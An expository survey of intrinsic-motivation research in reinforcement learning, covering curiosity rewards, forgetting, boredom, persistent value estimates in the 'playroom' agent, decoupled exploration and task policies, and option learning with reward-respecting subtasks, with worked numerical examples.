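Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, trained an agent on the Atari game Jamesbond using random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the prediction error is the intrinsic reward. Every game began with the same image. The reward for that image should have fallen as the agent saw it repeatedly, but it kept rising during training.

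The researchers reproduced the effect in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had its own random pattern. An agent started in the centre and wandered for a million steps, unable to return to the centre except by a reset. The reward for the starting square fell when the agent was reset every 200 steps and rose when it was never reset. It also rose when the researchers gradually lengthened the episodes, even though each reset still returned the agent to the start. Longer episodes meant more training on other squares between visits, so the network forgot the start. An agent that gets better at surviving a game also lengthens its episodes, so improving can renew its interest in states it has long known.

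Hwang and colleagues measured the harm from forgetting in an agent that counted its visits, where they could control the forgetting exactly. The agent's bonus was one over the square root of the count, and they multiplied each count by a decay factor at every training iteration. In a MiniGrid task with six rooms, the agent reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps when it forgot nothing. With a decay factor of 0.9995 it did worse, and with 0.999 it earned almost no reward.

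A decay of 0.1 percent per iteration matters so much because it stops the counts from growing indefinitely. With a factor of 0.999, the count for a state that the agent visits once every 100 iterations levels off near 10, so its bonus never falls much below 0.32. Without forgetting, the bonus would be 0.01 after 10,000 visits. The decay therefore creates a permanent reward for known states, which in this case is much larger than the residue from the discount. However, the experiment demonstrates damage to exploration, not fixation on one event, and its uniform decay only approximates the uneven forgetting of networks.

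One remedy is to keep old examples and train on them again. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) explains that the predicting network learns mainly from recent states, and reports that replaying stored ones lowered the error on places the agent had already visited. Hwang and colleagues instead gave the agent several predictors. When the error rises sharply above its recent average, the agent stores the current predictor and starts a new one. It retrieves the old one when it returns to a similar scene. This reduced forgetting and improved scores in Atari games with widely varying scenes. However, the method has to recognise when two scenes are alike, which is close to the original problem of deciding which differences matter.

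### Boredom as a separate mechanism

In the 2004 algorithm, boredom is a side effect of better prediction. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) gave boredom its own component in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. Their agent has two predictors. One forecasts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The other uses only the current state, so its forecast depends on what the agent usually does there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two forecasts differ, and it is large when an action leads somewhere the agent's usual actions probably would not.

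The agent loses interest as it trains the second predictor to match the first. Its reward is the amount by which each round of training reduces the divergence between them. If one round lowers the divergence from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3, and if the next lowers it to 0.4, the reward is 0.1. Once the second predictor stops improving, the reward is zero, whereas in the playroom some reward remained. To earn more, the agent has to do something the second predictor has not yet learned to predict.

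Yu and colleagues argue that a curious agent without boredom would become "obsessive about a limited set of outcomes", since nothing would lower the value of an outcome it had seen many times. They add that boredom alone isn't enough, because an agent rewarded for the divergence itself, rather than for its reduction, could narrow its behaviour to a single action.

They tested the design in a simulated square with one point that pulled the agent in and several that pushed it away. Each agent acted for 30,000 steps, then trained for another 30,000 on what it had experienced. Across 128 runs, the bored agent's model of the world had an average error of 1.24 percent, compared with 22 percent for an agent that moved at random and often got stuck near the attracting point.

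Most of that advantage came from curiosity itself. An agent that earned reward whenever its forecasts improved, but had no boredom component, had an error of 1.29 percent and explored about as widely. The difference was statistically reliable but small. No agent in the comparison sought interesting outcomes without some other check on its reward, so the experiment did not test whether such an agent becomes obsessive. The simulator also contained no randomness, so the agents could eventually learn to predict every outcome.

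## Why the behaviour can outlast the interest

An agent chooses actions by their estimated value. Intrinsic reward influences its choices only through those estimates, so the agent can keep pursuing an event even as the reward for it fades. Barto and Şimşek noticed this pattern in 2005 while trying to find out how much intrinsic reward had contributed to the playroom agent's success.

### Skills with and without surprise

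Chentanez and colleagues compared an agent that had neither skills nor intrinsic reward with one that had both. Barto and Şimşek added a third agent that built the same kind of skills but received no reward for surprise. All three earned extrinsic reward only when the monkey cried out.

In the full playroom, the agents with skills did far better than the agent without them. Intrinsic reward did not improve results further, and it slowed learning when the researchers weighted it heavily. They had no space to print these results, but *Intrinsically Motivated RL*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts, where both worked, presents the comparison as a "more informative experiment". According to the slides, the 2004 algorithm is too persistent and too local, and will forever chase events it cannot predict.

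Barto and Şimşek reported results for a simpler playroom in which turning on the music was the only salient event, so each agent could learn at most one skill. They counted how often each agent made the monkey cry over 300,000 steps and averaged the counts over 50 repetitions. The skill again gave a clear advantage. Intrinsic reward improved performance only slightly, and performance fell as they raised the intrinsic weight τ from 1 to 5 to 10.

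The 2004 agent's speed therefore probably came mostly from its skills. The slight gain from intrinsic reward is hard to interpret because the plot shows only averages, not how much the runs varied. The decline with τ is more informative, because if the extra reward were merely useless, the agent would have performed equally well at every weight.

### Too persistent and too local

Barto and Şimşek traced the poor results to two faults. The intrinsic reward was "too persistent", meaning that the agent placed a high value on certain actions long after the reward for them had disappeared. The reward also propagated poorly. Its effect stayed close to the event that produced it, so it gave little guidance to an agent elsewhere in the room.

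Q-learning helps explain the second fault, because each visit carries value back only one step. The value spreads further only if the agent repeatedly approaches the event from a distance. An agent that stays beside the light switch seldom does this, so persistence probably also makes the reward more local.

The researchers then tried a different reward, based on improvement in the option models:

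rⁱₜ = Σ [ Pₜ(s′ | s, o) − Pₜ₋₁(s′ | s, o) ]

The sum covers every option o, every state s where the option can start and every state s′ that counts as reaching its goal. Suppose practice raises the model's score for reaching the music from one of these starting states, and the score goes from 0.60 to 0.64. The agent receives 0.04 times the intrinsic weight. It receives nothing for turning on the music if its predictions stay the same, and it loses reward if the score drops.

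This reward addresses both faults in principle. The agent can receive it far from the music, wherever its prediction improves. The total is also limited, because successive changes add up to the difference between the last score and the first. Before weighting, the total from any one starting state is at most γ. However, an option may have many starting states, and the agent can collect a little reward from each.

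The new reward helped the agent early in learning but later distracted it. Barto and Şimşek explained that the agent kept receiving reward for changes in its model as well as for the monkey's cries. They plotted the result for τ = 5 and found the same general pattern at other weights. Rewarding improvement changed the timing of the benefit, but intrinsic reward still competed with the task.

Barto and Şimşek blamed the slower learning on the persistence they called "obsessive-compulsive", but they did not report how long it lasted or how often each agent returned to the music. The evidence for fixation is their analysis of the agent's values, together with the falling performance.

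Some intrinsic reward never disappears, even when the agent fully predicts an event, but it is probably too small to explain the fall. In the simpler playroom, the agent had to turn the music off before it could turn it on again, so each full cycle took at least six actions. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, an endless series of fully predicted music events is worth at most about 1.7. Making the monkey cry over and over is worth about 6.7 if each cry brings a reward of 1, so an agent with accurate values would choose the monkey.

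### How slowly a value fades

Two states that support each other's value can keep an agent's estimates high for a long time. The following example is calculated from the Q-learning rule, not measured in the playroom, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the values Barto and Şimşek chose for a maze experiment a year later.

Suppose that the agent has its eye and hand on the light switch. Flicking it in the dark leads to the lit room, and flicking it again leads back to the dark. Both flicks have the same value, Q, and neither brings any reward now. Each update gives

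Q ← 0.9 · Q + 0.1 · [ 0 + 0.99 · Q ] = 0.999 · Q

The value falls by a fraction α(1 − γ), or 0.1 percent, per update, so it takes about 693 updates of each state to halve. The intrinsic reward halves in about seven occurrences, so the value takes roughly a hundred times as long to halve as the reward does.

The loop causes this delay. If the flick led to a state worth nothing, the same update would remove 10 percent of its value each time, so the value would also halve in about seven updates. In the loop, the agent's value estimate for the light is high because its estimate for the dark is high, and vice versa, so each estimate corrects the other only slightly.

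The table shows how both values change from the start of learning, assuming that the agent updates the two states together and that the rewards for light and darkness fade at the same rate.

| Updates of each state | Reward for the latest flick, if it fades to zero | Value of flicking, if the reward fades to zero | Value of flicking, if 1 percent of the reward remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99τ | 0.10τ | 0.10τ |
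| 10 | 0.38τ | 0.64τ | 0.65τ |
| 45 | 0.01τ | 0.95τ | 0.99τ |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.90τ | τ |
| 700 | almost 0 | 0.50τ | τ |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | 0.14τ | τ |

The value peaks after about 45 updates, when the reward has already shrunk by 99 percent. In the last column, which includes the residue left by the 2004 formula, the value never falls. The agent becomes bored in the sense that each flick earns very little, yet its estimate of the value of flicking keeps rising toward τ. It will stop flicking for good only when it values something else more.

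The delay is even longer when counted in actions. An agent that alternates between light and darkness updates only one state per flick, so it needs about 1,300 flicks to halve the value. The value also falls only when the agent flicks the switch. If the agent wanders off, the old estimate stays in the table and can lead it to start flicking again when it returns.

A designer could shorten the delay by lowering γ. With γ = 0.9, the value halves in about 69 updates. But the monkey, fourteen steps away, would then lose most of its value. Raising α also speeds up forgetting, but it makes every estimate noisier.

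Barto and Şimşek suggested making intrinsic reward temporary, so that the agent's problem would eventually revert to the one its designers specified. The problem does revert as soon as the reward is gone, but the agent acts on its values, and the calculation shows that these still reflect the old problem.

### Whether one task is a fair test

Barto and Şimşek argued that performance on one extrinsic task is the wrong measure of intrinsic reward, because intrinsic reward is meant to build skills that help with many later tasks. They therefore did not accept that their results counted against intrinsic reward as a whole. They saw the short-term loss as a larger version of the exploration–exploitation dilemma, the choice between trying something new and using what already works.

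The reply is reasonable when applied to the time an agent spends learning. Practising several skills can delay an agent's first task but may help it finish later ones faster. In the simpler playroom, the agent had only one event to learn from and one task to do, so broad skills had little chance to be useful.

But the reply does not account for persistence. The researchers report that the agent continued after it had learned the behaviour well, when the extra repetitions were no longer building skill. The agent without intrinsic reward also built the music skill. A fair test of the argument, which Barto and Şimşek did not run in 2005, would give both kinds of agent many later tasks and compare the skills they bring to those tasks.

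They proposed dividing such learning into a developmental phase, in which the agent would receive only intrinsic reward, and a mature phase, in which it would receive only extrinsic reward. They thought a strict separation was neither realistic nor necessary, but useful for studying the problem. But if the agent kept the same value function in the mature phase, it would also keep the old intrinsic values.

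### Separate values for exploring and for the task

An agent can avoid this carry-over by keeping two value functions. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, explain that when designers add an exploration bonus to the task reward, the bonus persists in the agent's value estimates. The agent may then explore too much or get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Their agent learns a value Q from extrinsic reward and a value U from exploration reward, and chooses the action with the highest

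Q(s, a) + κ · U(s, a)

The weight κ takes effect when the agent chooses an action. If the designer sets κ to 0, the agent immediately acts on the task alone. In the older design, changing the weight affects only future rewards, and the agent still has to unlearn the effects of past bonuses.

Morere and Ramos tested this in Cliff Walking, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off an edge. They switched exploration off after 30 episodes and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agent that learned separate values for reward and exploration kept performing well, while the agent that added exploration bonuses to its reward got much worse.

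In a second grid world, an agent drove a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger. The researchers stopped exploration once the agent had done well in five consecutive tests. Both designs reached this target in nine out of ten runs, but the agent with separate values needed about 111 episodes and the other about 242. Afterwards, the agent with separate values had an average return of 0.08 and the other had −33.26, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

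These tests are direct evidence that bonuses remain in an agent's value estimates after the designer switches them off. They do not measure how long an agent takes to recover, because in Cliff Walking the researchers stopped the agent's learning when they switched off the bonus. The tests also used a penalty of 1 for repeating a familiar action as the bonus, rather than a reward for surprise. Both signals enter the same value estimates, but a penalty would drive an agent away from a light switch.

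Şimşek and Barto (2006), in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, separated the two aims completely. They asked how an agent should act if its only purpose is to learn a good policy for later use. Their agent updates a task value function from extrinsic reward. It chooses actions with a behaviour value function, which it updates from intrinsic reward alone.

The intrinsic reward depends on how much the task values have improved:

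rⁱₜ = p + Σ [ Vᵐᵃˣₜ(s) − Vᵐᵃˣₜ₋₁(s) ]

Here Vᵐᵃˣ(s) is the highest value the agent has ever estimated for state s, the sum covers all states, and p is a small penalty for each action, set to −0.005. If Vᵐᵃˣ rises from 1.2 to 1.3 for one state and nothing else changes, the agent earns 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095. If the estimate then drops and climbs back to 1.3, the agent earns nothing for the recovery, so it cannot collect reward by letting an estimate go up and down.

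The researchers tested the method in a maze with four exits worth 1, 1, 2 and 5, where one move in ten did not go as intended. Across 400,000 moves and 30 trials, the agent learned a better policy and more accurate values than agents that moved at random, chose the action they had tried least often, or received only the penalty. The penalty-only agent received the same penalty, so the reward for improvement must account for the difference between the two.

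The successful agent "obsessively remained" in regions where its task values were improving, rather than exploring the maze evenly. This carried information about the exits back to the rest of the maze. The behaviour was not fixation, because the agent was still learning something useful for the task.

Even with separate values for behaviour and the task, old interest fades slowly. Şimşek and Barto used the same α and γ for both value functions, so the light-switch calculation applies to the behaviour values too. The penalty does eventually lead the agent to leave. If two states in a loop are each worth 1 when improvement stops, the penalty lowers their values to 0 after about 1,100 updates, and the agent then prefers untried actions, which start at 0. Meanwhile, the task values contain no intrinsic reward, and the agent can use them whenever it needs to perform the task.

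A second experiment came closer to the test that the 2005 argument called for. The agent first practised reaching the doorway between two rooms, then spent 60,000 steps using this skill to earn reward for reaching a far corner. Over 100 trials, the agent with the new intrinsic reward needed much less practice than the alternatives to reach the best performance. It never learned a skill that left it worse off than having no skill. However, the experiment covered only one skill and one later task, and the researchers chose the doorway and the length of practice themselves. They did not settle when exploration should end or how an agent should divide its time among several skills.

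### When separation helps and when it does not

Later work with neural networks confirms the benefit of separation but also shows a drawback. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) trained an exploration policy on the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, then used the experience it collected to train a second policy on extrinsic reward alone. They tested only the second policy on the task.

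They compared their method with ordinary training in two kinds of small world. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a grid and has to go right at every step to reach a reward in the corner. In Hallway, it has to walk along a corridor to a goal and stay there to earn more. Some corridors continue beyond the goal, so an agent that keeps exploring loses reward.

The table gives average test returns during training for four of the eleven tasks, each over five runs. All three agents used the same basic learning algorithm, and the bonus depended on how rarely the agent had visited a state.

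| Task | No bonus | Bonus, one policy | Bonus, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away, 20 more beyond it | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, none beyond it | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, 30 more beyond it | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

In DeepSea, the agent never found the reward without a bonus. In the longest corridors, an agent with one policy did worse with the bonus than without it, which matches what Barto and Şimşek saw at high intrinsic weights. Separate policies recovered all of that loss in one corridor and part of it in the other. But they did worse than a single policy in DeepSea and, with a prediction-error bonus, in one of the 30-cell corridors (0.52 against 1.16).

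The gains from separate policies were clearest when the designer had chosen the size of the bonus badly. Schäfer and colleagues varied the weight on the intrinsic reward from 0.01 to 100. In a ten-row DeepSea grid, two of their three agents with separate policies came close to the best possible return at almost every weight. But in Hallway, every method failed at very small and very large weights. On some of the harder tasks, separate policies reached high returns with up to 40 percent fewer episodes.

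The main difficulty is that the task policy learns from experience gathered by a separate exploration policy. If the exploration policy rarely takes the actions the task policy would take, the task policy's estimates become unreliable. When the researchers trained the exploration policy on intrinsic reward alone, the two policies drifted further apart. The task policy still solved DeepSea, even though the exploration policy never did well there, but its performance in Hallway appeared to suffer. A penalty for divergence kept the two policies closer and made the returns steadier.

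Separate value functions also can't supply information that the agent never collected. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* analyses an agent that is rewarded for visiting as varied a mixture of states as possible, with early visits counting most. In a three-state example, every policy that maximises this reward moves to a random state that reveals nothing about the world and stays there. A task policy trained on that experience would have nothing useful to learn from, even though its objective excludes the exploration reward. Separate value functions therefore protect the task from the exploring policy's fixation, but they do not prevent the fixation.

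*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) describes a method that links intrinsic and extrinsic reward more closely. The method trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and gives each one a second value function for extrinsic reward. A base policy then learns from the changes that would make the exploratory policies better at the task. An exploratory policy can therefore follow a useless interest without making it a goal of the base policy.

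### Keeping the exploring values up to date

The behaviour can also persist because many modern agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that these agents usually store each bonus as it was when they earned it. A state that was new a thousand episodes ago is still stored with the bonus it earned then, so the agent learns to seek a mixture of current and outdated rewards.

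A related problem arises when the agent updates its policy only at the end of an episode. It may find the most novel state and stay there until the episode ends, even as the bonus shrinks, because its policy cannot change sooner. In 2025, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* still described excessive exploration of well-understood states as a consequence of persistent bonuses, and cited the playroom paper.

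Whitney and colleagues also trained separate policies for exploration and the task, and recalculated each bonus whenever the agent used it for training. They gave the exploration values a higher learning rate and more updates per step. This shortens the delay in the light-switch example without disturbing the task values, which can still be updated slowly. The agent chooses actions by multiplying the probabilities from the two policies, so it favours actions that are both novel and promising for the task.

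In a 40-by-40 grid, each agent started with 20 episodes of experience from a skilled policy. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while an agent with a single policy and a bonus kept exploring. The separated agent learned the route as quickly as the agent without a bonus, and explored far more than either of the other two during training. In simulated control tasks with rare rewards, it needed several times less data to learn than an agent that explored at random.

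Another approach is to include information about the agent's changing interest in its state. Şimşek and Barto had noted that, in theory, the state should include what the agent has learned so far, but they left this out because the number of states would be enormous. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) adds only the quantities that determine the bonus, such as visit counts. If the state includes the number of times the agent has flicked a switch, the agent can learn a low value for the fifty-first flick while still valuing the first. However, adding this information makes the learning problem larger.

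### Bonuses that do not wait for a reward

With many exploration bonuses, interest begins only after the agent has received a reward. The playroom agent, for example, had no reason to approach the light switch until it had flicked it by accident. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) notes that a reward bonus by itself can only encourage an agent to return to something, even if the agent learns its bonuses in a separate value function. Some designs avoid this by making untried actions look good from the start. Morere and Ramos penalised only familiar actions in their grid worlds, and Whitney and colleagues gave untried actions a high exploring value.

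The agent that Wahab and colleagues built adds a bonus directly to the value of each action when choosing what to do. To compute the bonus, it trains a network to reproduce a random function that assigns an arbitrary number to every action in every state. The bonus is the size of the network's error, or the largest error if there are several pairs of function and network. The error is usually large for an action unlike anything the agent has tried, so such an action gets a large bonus before the agent has ever taken it.

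The network does not learn the numbers directly. It learns them as if they were values, from an artificial reward:

r = f(s, a) − γ · f(s′, a′)

Suppose f is 3 for the current action and 2 for the next one, with γ = 0.99. The artificial reward is 3 − 0.99 × 2 = 1.02. Once the network has learned the next action's value of 2, it can learn the correct value for the current action, 1.02 + 0.99 × 2 = 3, and the error disappears. Until then, an error at the next step also produces an error at this step. The bonus can therefore lead the agent toward distant, unfamiliar places, which the playroom reward did poorly.

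Wahab and colleagues tested exploration alone, without extrinsic reward, in a DeepSea grid with 50 rows and 1,275 reachable squares. Their agent visited every square within 10,000 episodes. Two agents that learned separate values from reward bonuses found new squares at a similar rate at first but largely stopped early in training, although one kept finding a few more.

The researchers also tried a version that learned the random numbers directly. It covered less of the grid, probably because its bonuses shrank too quickly. Some persistence is useful, because an agent that loses interest at once may never reach places that take many steps to find. Wahab and colleagues wanted the bonus to last about as long as the agent needs to learn its task values.

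With extrinsic reward, their agent learned fastest and had the best final performance in four standard exploration problems. In six Atari games, with only three runs each, it did about as well as the reward-bonus agents, and no agent did well in Private Eye, one of the hardest games. The bonuses always shrank to zero in their experiments, but no existing theory guarantees this when the agent's policy keeps changing. The size of the bonus still mattered, since a larger one helped in a task where the agent had to swim against a current to find the main reward but hurt in two tasks that needed less exploration.

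## What option learning saves and what it does not

Practice at the light switch raises the playroom agent's behaviour values, which can keep the agent at the switch long after the reward has faded. It also builds a light-on option, which the designers wanted the agent to keep. In their view, much of what looks like fixation is useful practice, because the agent gains a reusable skill from the time it spends on a trivial event. Whether the skill is worth that time depends on how efficiently the agent learns its options and how much surplus options hinder it later.

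### How one action trains many options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) presented options as a small extension of ordinary reinforcement learning that lets a single choice take many steps to carry out. The states where an option can start form its initiation set. Its termination rule, β(s), gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. For the light-on option, β is 1 when the light has just come on and 0 otherwise.

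Soni and Singh print the update that the agent applies to an option's own value function. It moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward this target:

r + γ · β(s′) · λ + γ · [1 − β(s′)] · max Qₒ(s′, b)

Here r is the extrinsic reward for the step, λ is the fixed reward for completing option o, and Qₒ is the option's value function. The agent counts λ if the option ends in s′, or the value of the best next choice if it continues.

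In intra-option learning, the agent applies this update to every option whose initiation set contains the current state. Suppose it flicks the switch in the dark, with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and no extrinsic reward. The light-on option ends, so its target is 0.9. The light-off option needs one more flick, so its target is 0.9² = 0.81. The music option still needs three actions to find and press the blue block, so its target is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Once the agent has good estimates for the later steps, one flick improves all three skills.

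Option models have a stricter condition, as the agent updates them only after actions that the option's own policy would have chosen.

Intra-option learning reduces the practice an agent needs, but it helps least when the agent is fixated. An agent that keeps toggling the light sees only the same two states. For the music option, it learns the value of flicking the switch in those states, but not how to find the block.

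### What remains after boredom

Soni and Singh's experiments with a robot dog offer some evidence that an agent can still use its skills after the intrinsic reward that led it to learn them is gone. In a third experiment, they gave the robot the options it had learned earlier but specified no salient events, so it received no intrinsic reward. Early in the run, it still captured the ball, reached the sound, and brought the ball to the sound. It quickly learned the full task and then completed it fairly consistently.

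However, these skills were far from trivial, because the designers had chosen salient events that covered most of the task. The experiment shows that a robot can reuse a relevant skill after becoming bored, but not what happens to a robot that has practised irrelevant skills.

Barto and colleagues, who trusted later tasks to sort out irrelevant skills, added that intrinsic reward "shouldn't miss too much". False alarms are easier to tolerate than misses because later learning can give a useless option a low value, but it cannot evaluate a useful option that the agent never built.

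Some filter on the possible options is still necessary. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes finding a good set of options as combinatorially hard, because a designer or an algorithm must choose all three parts of every option together. Even a world with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ fixed policies, 2¹⁰ initiation sets and 2¹⁰ sets of end states, which combine into about a trillion possible options. A list of salient events reduces this number to one option per event.

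### When extra options slow the agent

The playroom agent builds an option for every salient event it encounters, whether or not the event matters. The case for doing so rests on the assumption that a useless option does little harm once the agent has learned its low value. But the agent has to learn that value separately in each state where the option can start, and until then it may choose the option over other actions.

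Soni and Singh ran into this problem with the robot's built-in skill for approaching the ball. The skill ended when the ball filled a large enough part of the camera image, and the right threshold depended on the lighting. They kept one option and let the robot adjust its threshold, because they expected learning to be slower with more options, one for each threshold.

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) measured how much extra options can slow learning, using an algorithm adapted from the one used in the playroom but without intrinsic reward. The world had 104 states in four rooms joined by four doorways. The agent started at a random place in the upper-left room and received a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower-right corner. One move in five went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. The researchers gave some agents an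 option for reaching each doorway and counted the steps each agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over 50 runs.

| Options the agent had | Learning compared with an agent without options |
|---|---|
| Four perfect options, available everywhere from the start | Slower |
| The same options, available after 20 episodes | Faster |
| The same options from the start, but not in the goal's room | Faster |
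| Four options learned from stored experience after 20 episodes | Faster, but replaying the experience without options helped equally |
| Perfect options from the start, with high initial values for every choice in both agents | The same |

The agent with the most freedom to use options did worst, although it did not have to learn them and could still take every ordinary action. All values started at 0, so the agent chose at random until it first found the goal. Each option it picked took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal.

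Adding options quickly makes a long run of ordinary actions less likely. If an agent chooses at random among four actions and four options, its chance of choosing five ordinary actions in a row is roughly (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. With twelve options, the chance falls to (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 percent, and the five actions must also go in the right direction. Jong and colleagues let the agent abandon an option as soon as another choice had a higher value, but this could not help before the first reward, when every value was still 0.

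This agent kept returning to doorways because of the choices available to it, though an observer might think it was fixated on them. It received no reward there, so habituation would not have changed its behavior.

The successful agents avoided the problem because the researchers limited when or where the options were available. After 20 episodes, the agent had a rough value function and could identify doorways that lay in the wrong direction. Removing the options from the goal's room worked from the first episode but required the designer to know where the goal was. The playroom agent has neither protection, since it starts building options before it has found any extrinsic reward.

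Şimşek and Barto took a similar precaution in their 2006 test of skill learning. They made the doorway skill available only in the west room, because in the east room even a well-learned skill might have diverted the agent from its goal in a far corner of that room. This restriction suited their purpose of measuring how well the agent had learned the skill. But it also means that their finding that the agent never acquired a harmful skill applies only to an agent that cannot use the skill in the wrong room.

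An agent that replayed its stored experience four times, without creating any options, improved as much as one that used the same experience to learn four options. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to options may therefore come from extra updates to the agent's value estimates. The playroom agents with skills in the 2005 comparison also made extra updates through their option models, which could explain part of their advantage.

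High initial values removed the harm by making untried choices look better than familiar ones, so the agent did not keep returning to doorways. But they also removed the benefit, and even an agent with an extra option leading straight to the goal learned no faster, because it still had to try the inferior choices often enough to rule them out.

Jong and colleagues found options more promising when they replaced ordinary actions. One agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only ordinary actions inside it. It learned very quickly because it no longer had to explore every square of the other three rooms. But the researchers again knew which actions the agent could do without.

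Later theory helps explain why results differ so much between tasks. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) studied worlds with rare rewards and no randomness. They found, in theory and in experiments, that skills help less when solutions are harder to compress, which roughly means that the solutions share fewer sequences of actions. The playroom is a more favourable case than a house full of unrelated switches would be, because its designers made the harder events build on the easier ones.

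Useless options can also take up an agent's time even when each has a low score. Bagaria and colleagues had the agent choose options in proportion to their scores, so fifty useless options that score 0.1 each would together be chosen as often as one useful option that scores 5.

### Subtasks that keep the main reward in force

A skill is more likely to be useful if its training takes the main task into account. Training for the playroom's options does this only partly, because each option gives the same fixed reward for success, however good or bad the resulting state is for the task. Many other methods leave out the task's reward entirely and train an option to reach its target by the shortest path.

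Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed subtasks that keep the original reward and add a bonus for stopping when some feature of the state is high. A feature is a number that describes the state, such as 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. If the option stops after K steps in state S, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

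R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹ · zᵢ(S)

The R terms are the main task's rewards, and zᵢ is the stopping value for feature i:

zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's estimate of the state's value for the main task, computed as a weighted sum of features in which feature xᵢ has weight wᵢ. The bonus weight, w̄ᵢ, is one of the highest values wᵢ takes over time, so the agent values the state as if the feature mattered about as much as it ever does.

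Suppose the agent is in a dark state worth 2 for the main task, and a nearby lit state is also worth 2. The light has a current weight of 0.3 and a bonus weight of 1, so stopping in the lit state is worth 2 + (1 − 0.3) = 2.7. Ignoring discounting over the few steps involved, the option takes the agent to the light if it loses no reward on the way. If the agent would lose 1, the total drops to 1.7, and the option does better to stop where it is. The option stops whenever the value of stopping is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

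The formula could also screen out trivial events. If the light never affects the main task, its weight stays at 0, so its highest weight is also 0 and the bonus disappears. Sutton and colleagues explain that a subtask is generally useful only if the feature's weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. Habituation depends only on how well the agent predicts the event, not on how the event affects the task.

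But this screening works only after the agent has learned something about the main task. Before it finds any extrinsic reward, all the weights may be 0, in which case no feature earns a bonus. Intrinsic reward was supposed to help at this stage. Sutton and colleagues did not test the screening, because they chose the features and set the bonus weights by hand.

They compared the two kinds of option in a world of 72 squares, with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step through a grey area between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. The best route went around the grey area and had a discounted return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. The reward-respecting option for reaching the hallway learned this detour, while the shortest-path option went straight through the grey area.

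The agent moved at random for 50,000 steps to learn models of its actions and options, then used the models to plan a route to the goal. Planning found the best route in every case. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with ordinary actions alone, but slower with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the shortest-path option was seldom part of a good route, or that considering a fifth choice in each state added more computation than the option saved. The reward-respecting option added the same computation but saved more than it added.

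The result depends on the bonus weight. With a weight of 1, the option avoided the grey area. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was intermediate, though planning was still fast. With a weight of 100, it took the shortest path and lost its advantage. A weight of 0.1 sped up planning at first but slowed it later.

An invented example shows how a large bonus undoes the protection. A detour takes 12 steps with no penalty, while the direct path takes 8 steps, with a penalty of 1 on each of the third, fourth and fifth. With γ = 0.99 and a stopping value of 1, the detour is worth 0.90 and the direct path −1.98. With a stopping value of 100, the detour is worth 89.5 and the direct path 90.3. The main reward still counts in full, but the gain from reaching the hallway four steps sooner now outweighs the penalties. A designer who sets the bonus weight too high faces the same problem as one who sets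 the intrinsic weight τ too high.

The advantage carried over to a larger world with four rooms, where moves went in the intended direction only two times in three. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent four options of one kind at a time and measured how quickly planning raised its estimate of the starting state's value. Reward-respecting options were fastest, followed by shortest-path options and then by eigenoptions, which follow the layout of the world and ignore reward. Options from the option-critic method came last. Planning with ordinary actions alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all four kinds of option, though the researchers caution that this difference may not be meaningful.

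Option-critic also learns from the main reward, but its options have no separate stopping bonuses, and it performed poorly. It rarely learned four distinct, useful skills, and its options were unreliable in parts of the world that the agent seldom visited. The main reward alone is therefore not enough to produce a good collection of skills, which also needs something to make the skills differ.

In all these experiments, the agent gathered its experience without choosing what to practise. The results show that a better subtask produces a more useful option, but not how often an agent would pursue the hallway if reaching it also brought intrinsic reward.

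### Sutton's plan for choosing and discarding subtasks

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, wants agents to choose the features themselves. He calls his proposed design OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of one of his talks, lists five steps that the agent continually repeats. It constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on the feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. Sutton and colleagues had already named the 2004 playroom work as an earlier example of the last four steps.

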